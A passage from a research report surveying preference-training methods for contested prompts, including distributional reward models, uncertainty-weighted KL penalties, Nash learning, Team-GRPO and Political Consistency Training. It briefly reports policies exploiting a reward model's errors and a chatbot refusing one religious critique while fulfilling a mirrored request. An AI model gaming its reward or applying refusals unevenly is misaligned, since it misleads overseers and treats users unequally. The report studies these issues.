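None of these experiments sorted prompts by how much raters disagreed. Li and colleagues used a reward model but reported averages over whole benchmarks. Ge and colleagues studied mathematics, as did Bay and Yearick. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) comes closer by normalizing rewards separately for groups of people with different preferences, but it bases this correction on each group's past rewards rather than on how much raters disagree about a prompt.

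The Community Alignment dataset could support a direct test, since many of its prompts have judgments from several people. Researchers could fit one reward model to the individual votes, then use it to train three copies of a policy, one with no division, one with batch-wide division and one with per-prompt division. They would need to stop all three at the same overall KL divergence before comparing how far stances had moved on closely divided prompts and on nearly unanimous ones.

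If the argument is right, per-prompt division should increase movement on contested prompts relative to unanimous ones, and batch-wide division should not. Giving each policy several answers per prompt that take opposing stances but are similar in quality would help show whether the extra movement followed the majority's opinion, a shared taste in style or the reward model's errors.

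## Training methods that treat disagreement differently

Whether a flat reward is a fault depends on what a model should do when people disagree. There are at least six possible answers, and each requires a different change to training.

| When raters split, the model should | Method | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference model's behavior | Flat rewards, or dropping disputed answers | Reward margin |
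| Take account of the range of opinion | Reward models that predict a distribution of scores | Reward margin |
| Be cautious | Stronger KL penalties, or less divisive choices among finished answers | Policy objective |
| Serve people well on average | Nash learning | Policy objective |
| Give each view as often as people hold it | Team-GRPO | Policy objective and source of the target |
| Meet a standard set in advance | Political Consistency Training | Source of the target |

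### Leaving the reference model alone

If half the raters prefer each answer, a developer has no reason from their votes to make either one more common. On this view, a flat reward is the right result, and training should leave the model as it was. Zhang and colleagues come close to this view when they say a reward model should ideally score such answers as tied.

A developer can't rely on the votes to produce this outcome, because real reward models often give contested answers very different scores, and per-prompt normalization enlarges even tiny differences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a more direct method, "drop-on-disagreement". Two AI judges rate each sampled answer, and the algorithm divides the gap between their ratings by the largest possible gap. On a five-point scale, ratings of 2 and 5 give 0.75. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the algorithm replaces the answer's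 reward with the mean reward of the group's undisputed answers. The answer's advantage is then exactly zero, so normalization can't enlarge it.

This rule drops individual answers, but training can still change how the model responds to the prompt. Suppose the judges disagree about a left-wing and a right-wing answer but agree that a balanced answer is good and a refusal is bad. Training will make the balanced answer more common, and the disputed answers will tend to become less likely because all the probabilities must add up to 1. *Judging the Judges* uses the rule to remove unreliable ratings rather than to respect differences in values. Two AI judges could easily agree on a question that divides people.

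A more basic objection is that the reference model's answers already express a stance. Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one dataset made a model's answers much more neutral on immigration, while fine-tuning on another made them more supportive. If the rewards are then flat, preference training preserves whichever stance the fine-tuning data produced. If 80% of a model's answers support immigration, that share will stay the same even if only half the raters agree with them.

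Fang and colleagues object instead that a small margin does not represent disagreement explicitly. A tied score looks the same whether a question divides people or nobody cares about the answer. If nobody cares, a model can give either answer, but on a divisive question it may need to acknowledge both sides.

Both criticisms are fair, though neither shows that the tied score is wrong, since the votes are tied. But tied votes can't justify the stance the model already had. Leaving the reference model's stance unchanged makes most sense for a developer who has measured that stance and is willing to defend it.

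### Recording the disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* keeps some of the information that a single score discards. Its reward models give each answer a distribution of scores, which is meant to cover the range of raters' opinions. In one version, this is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √( s_A² + s_B² ) )

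where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, as in Bradley–Terry fitting. A nearly even vote can now come either from similar means or from large standard deviations. The second version has a fixed set of evenly spaced scores and gives each one a probability.

These distributions represent disagreement among raters, not uncertainty from a lack of data. More votes would make the estimates more precise, but the distribution for a divisive answer should stay wide however many people judge it.

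To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, the researchers defined

r² = Var(μ) / ( Var(μ) + E[ s² ] )

The measure r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The remainder, 1 − r², comes from hidden context. The measure was tested on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others record which was more harmless. The reward model could not see which of these the rater had been asked to judge.

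| Training data | r², normal version | r², fixed-score version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture. It was an easy case, though, because the raters were following two different sets of instructions.

The researchers also used the distributions to make a reward model risk-averse, by scoring each answer at its 0.01 quantile, the value that only 1% of its distribution falls below. They tested this on pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The fixed-score version did so 32% of the time with the mean and 13% with the quantile. On ordinary prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time with either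 rule, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model. The researchers did not train a policy with these scores.

On a political question, risk-averse scoring could strongly favor one answer even when the mean rewards are equal. Suppose the left-wing, right-wing and balanced answers all have a mean reward of 0, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first two and 0.5 for the balanced one. Scoring by the 0.01 quantile puts the balanced answer about 3.5 points ahead, so training would push hard toward it.

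That seems sensible if a chatbot should avoid answers that a large part of the public hates. But with the 0.01 quantile, if the fixed-score version learned the raters' opinions perfectly, any group larger than 1% could veto an answer by strongly disliking it, even if the answer was true.

### Separating quality from disagreement

Comparisons alone can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted vote share unchanged. For example, if A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted share of raters who prefer A is 76%. The share is still 76% if all the means and standard deviations are doubled.

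Multiplying everything by one number doesn't affect r², because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. But raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could in principle have its own multiplier. In that case, a developer looking for contested prompts can't tell from the votes whether opinions are more spread out on an immigration question than on a cooking question.

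The solution that Fang and colleagues propose is to give each answer two extra yes-or-no labels, or *anchors*. One records whether the answer's quality is above a low threshold, τ₁, and the other whether it is above a high threshold, τ₂. If the probabilities of a yes are q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals them, then

s = ( τ₂ − τ₁ ) / ( z₁ − z₂ )  and  μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

For example, with thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that 84% of people put above the low threshold and 16% put above the high one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, because more people have an extreme opinion of the answer.

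Fang and colleagues tested this on four datasets with split votes. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model chooses the better of two answers. The Bradley–Terry model scored 72%, and a normal-distribution model without anchors scored 73%. Adding anchors raised accuracy to between 78% and 82%. The gains were less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where one anchored model scored 58.2%, below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

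They also trained policies with PPO and used a separate reward model to judge the results. Policies trained with anchored rewards kept performing well, while those trained on the normal-distribution model without anchors soon got worse as they learned to exploit its errors.

The anchors in these experiments came from an existing reward model or an AI judge. They added outside information about quality, which may explain part of the improvement. They gave no direct information about how much people disagree. To measure disagreement, a developer would have to ask a sample of people whether each answer was above each threshold. Chua and colleagues collected similar data when they asked Malaysian participants which answers they would accept.

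A bell curve may also be the wrong shape for the ratings. If half the raters score an answer 1 out of 5 and the other half score it 5, a normal distribution fitted to their ratings centers on 3, which nobody chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analyzes the individual helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 and finds separated clusters in 28% of cases. Some of these clusters must be due to chance, since each answer had only a few ratings. The paper's reward models can learn distributions with more than one peak.

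Even with better reward distributions, policy training needs one number for each answer, so someone has to choose between the mean, a low quantile or some other summary. On a contested prompt, that choice can matter more than the shape of the distribution.

### Caution during training

Another response to an uncertain score is to let it move the policy less. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, do this by multiplying the KL penalty by the variance of the reward estimate, σ². If all the answers to a prompt have the same variance, the optimal policy is

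π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^( r(x, y) / ( β σ²(x) ) )

The penalty weight on each prompt x is effectively βσ²(x), where σ²(x) is the variance on that prompt. With β = 0.1, a 60/40 vote normally leads to a policy that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. This falls to 73% if the variance is 4, and to 60%, matching the vote share, if it is 10. These figures assume that the reference model gives both answers equally often. Normalizing the rewards per prompt doesn't cancel this effect, because the method changes the penalty rather than the reward.

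Banerjee and colleagues give the same formula for cases where the variance differs between answers to one prompt, but it is only approximate in those cases. The formula would make the policy depend on where the zero of the reward scale lies, which is arbitrary for Bradley–Terry scores. The exact solution includes a correction that removes this dependence.

In one experiment, researchers trained ten reward models on the same preference data and calculated the variance of their scores. They then trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with a penalty weighted by that variance. The average rewards were statistically indistinguishable, but 29% of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty did worse than the reference model, compared with 5% of those trained with the weighted penalty. The weighted penalty also reduced this risk in all six experiments with larger policies,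 although in one the risk only fell from 48% to 41%.

The larger policies learned from AI judges that had to imagine a diverse population rating a text's aesthetic value. Each judge gave a range of scores, which was wider where people were likely to disagree. This task is closer to a contested question of taste, but the experiment treated the midpoint of the range as the text's true value and everything else as noise.

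Mistaking estimation error for rater disagreement can defeat the method's purpose. Suppose 10,000 raters split 60/40, and ten reward models all learn a margin of 0.41. Their scores hardly vary, so the penalty stays weak and the policy gives the majority's answer nearly every time, even though 40% of raters disagree with it. To protect the minority, the penalty would have to be based on variance between raters.

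### Less divisive answers without retraining

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and be cautious when choosing which answer to show. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, have a model write several answers to a prompt and score each by its *entropic value*:

V(y) = −( 1 / κ ) · log E[ e^( −κ R(y) ) ]

R(y) is a randomly chosen rater's satisfaction with answer y, and κ sets how much weight low ratings get. As κ approaches zero, the entropic value V approaches the average rating. Suppose half the raters give one answer 10 and the other half give it 4, while everyone gives a second answer 6.5. The first answer has the higher average, 7, but with κ = 1 its entropic value is 4.7, below the second answer's 6.5, so the rule selects the second answer.

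One version of the method picks the answer with the smallest spread of ratings among those whose entropic values are close to the best. Zou and colleagues tested it on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot requests, with several human raters per answer. It raised the average human rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and lowered the standard deviation among raters from 0.67 to 0.55, compared with choosing the answer with the highest estimated average rating.

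Most of the benefit came on divisive prompts. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the average rating rose by about one point, and the method won 51% of comparisons with the baseline, tied 45% and lost 4%. On the 20% with the least disagreement, the average rating rose by only 0.125.

The rule was designed to avoid disagreement, but it also raised average satisfaction, probably because estimated averages are less reliable for divisive answers. When a model picks the answer with the highest estimate, that estimate is often too high by chance, and penalizing spread makes this error less likely. If the estimates were very accurate, penalizing spread should instead lower average satisfaction somewhat.

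Most developers don't have several human ratings for every new answer, so Zou and colleagues instead reword an answer several times and measure how much its reward changes. This measure correlated with human disagreement at 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. It also identified 64% of the most divisive fifth of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The measure is therefore useful for screening, but it could fail to detect deep disagreement about the content of a political answer if the reward model scores every wording similarly.

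### Serving people on average

The methods for caution give extra weight to the people who like an answer least. A utilitarian would instead want the highest average benefit across all users, which standard reward training does not guarantee. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a training method can fall short. Its *distortion* is

( highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve ) / ( average utility of the trained policy )

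in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the possible benefit. "Allowed" policies are those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

In the model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability σ( b · (u_A − u_B) ), where u_A and u_B are the user's values for the two answers. The number b measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. (The paper calls it β, but this report uses β for the KL penalty weight.) At b = 4, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 98% of the time.

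Some distortion is unavoidable with one comparison per user. Suppose 17% of users value a special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 83% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At b = 4, every pair of answers splits 50/50, so the reward is flat and the votes can't be used to identify the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of the others.

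*Nash learning from human feedback* comes close to the best possible guarantee. It does not give each answer a score. Instead, it treats training as a game between two policies, in which a policy's payoff is how often raters prefer its answers minus how often they prefer its opponent's. At equilibrium, the trained policy wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other allowed policy. One of those opponents is the policy with the highest average utility, and holding it to a draw limits how much worse the trained policy can be. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most

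( b / 2 ) · ( 1 + e^(−b) ) / ( 1 − e^(−b) )

which is 2.07 at b = 4. No method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee less when there are many possible answers.

Standard reward training has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, its distortion at b = 4 is between 2.07 and 4.30. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with b. In the example that proves this, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the two remaining answers in the wrong order, and the KL limit restricts the policy to those two. DPO has the same weakness.

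The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match, and *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that standard training does well when they are similar. Nash learning's practical advantage is therefore probably smaller than in the worst cases.

Nash learning also moves the policy less on contested prompts. With two answers and a KL penalty, it multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by e^((2p − 1)/β), where p is A's vote share. The exponent is zero for an even split, so the policy stays at the reference model. For a 60/40 vote and β = 0.1, the favored answer rises from 50% to 88%. Standard training would raise it to 98%, though β doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two methods. Without the penalty, Nash learning always gives the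 majority answer, however small the majority.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions whether a policy should be trained to face an adversarial opponent. Real users compare a model's answers with ordinary alternatives, so a policy trained for the worst opponent may be too pessimistic.

A policy can also do well on average while serving a minority badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population but not groups within it. Training separately for every combination of overlapping groups would give each combination a guarantee, but the number of combinations can double with each added group. The paper looks for a single policy that would protect every group.

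### Matching the spread of opinion

If 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it, training could aim for a model that gives the supporters' answer 60% of the time and the opponents' answer 40% of the time. The optimal model at β = 1 can match these shares only if the reference model starts with the right odds. Gao and colleagues' Team-GRPO trains directly toward the target shares.

Let t(y) be the share of people who give answer y to a survey question. The policy samples K answers to the question, and answer k earns the reward

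r_k = 2 · t(y_k) − ( share of the other K − 1 answers that are the same as y_k )

The first term favors popular answers and the second discourages repetition. Together, they give the highest average reward to a policy whose answers match the survey.

Ordinary GRPO can't learn this with two samples per question. Both answers get the repetition penalty if they match, and neither does otherwise, so subtracting the group's mean always cancels it. Only the preference for the more popular answer remains, which is why GRPO collapsed onto the majority's view in the earlier experiment with survey questions.

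Team-GRPO credits each answer with what it adds to the group's total reward. Suppose the target is 60% A and 40% B. If the other sample is A, the total is 0.4 with another A and 2.0 with a B. If the other sample is B, the total is 2.0 with an A and −0.4 with another B. A and B have the same average payoff only when the policy gives A 60% of the time, so training settles there.

The questions in that experiment came from the GlobalOpinionQA dataset, and the model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. Before training, its average squared error on 510 unseen questions was 0.197.

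| Samples per question | Error after GRPO | Error after Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 0.077 |

Larger groups prevented GRPO's complete collapse but left its error more than twice that of Team-GRPO.

The researchers also trained the model on open-ended prompts with a reward that combined quality and variety. With two samples per prompt, the model trained with Team-GRPO gave an average of 4.6 distinct answers in ten attempts, compared with 2.7 for GRPO. Its first answer scored somewhat lower, at 8.5 instead of 9.0. The added variety could be worth the lower score on matters of taste, where people may enjoy several kinds of poem.

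Training a model to match the public's spread of views is less clearly good for political advice. The model would choose its stance partly at random each time, so a person who asked the same question twice could get opposite views. Answering a survey as a random citizen is also a different task from speaking as an assistant, and an assistant could describe both views in a single answer.

The method also needs a target population. On Bumiputera privileges, for example, the model's answers would depend on whether the target was all young Malaysians, only Malays or only East Malaysians. Gao and colleagues advise developers to choose the population carefully, because the trained model will reproduce that population's opinions.

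### Setting the target directly

A developer could instead decide what a fair answer looks like and reward it without asking people which side they prefer. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Their method, Political Consistency Training, aims to make a model treat matching requests from the left and right alike. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

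Rewarding balance alone would encourage a model to hedge or refuse every political request. Rewarding helpfulness alone would encourage it to write whatever propaganda the user wanted. The method therefore mixes two kinds of training prompt. On one kind, an AI judge scores only how helpful the answer is. On the other, the judge compares the answer with two reference answers, one written to lean left and the other to lean right. It gives a score from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward is

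r = ( reward for balance, highest at a score of 3 ) × ( reward for helpfulness )

Because the two parts multiply, a perfectly balanced answer with no content earns almost nothing.

This reward can score left-wing and right-wing answers equally, as the pooled votes of two equal camps can, but it always scores a useful, balanced answer well above both. The prompt then has a large reward spread, and training pushes the policy toward balanced answers whether or not any rater asked for them.

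Phan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 prompts, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. GPT-5.5 then scored the results, so the model could not do well just by learning Gemini's quirks.

| Model | Balanced treatment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
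| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model beat every leading model in the comparison on both measures. It also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test of whether models help both political sides equally, which used quite different prompts. A system prompt asking for even-handedness was not a good substitute, since Anthropic's made answers more balanced but less helpful by about the same amount.

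The results show that a developer can train a model to meet a political standard, but not that the standard is fair. Gemini wrote both reference answers and judged how far each response was from them. If its left-wing reference is more extreme than its right-wing one, the midpoint moves left, and the trained model learns to treat that position as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked several models' reference answers for this problem before choosing Gemini's, but did not test human-written ones. They also decided which subjects count as opposites, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and the pairs mostly reflect American politics.

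Even with symmetrical references, the midpoint between two sides may not match public opinion. If 90% of people agree on an issue, a model halfway between the sides gives the other 10% far more weight than their share of the population. Some people would call that fair to minorities, and others false balance.

Phan and colleagues suggest that developers who want consensus could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before recommending a policy. They point to earlier work that simulated one with language models. A simulation would be cheap, but the models' political leanings could affect the outcome. A real assembly would have a better claim to speak for the public, though its members might still disagree.
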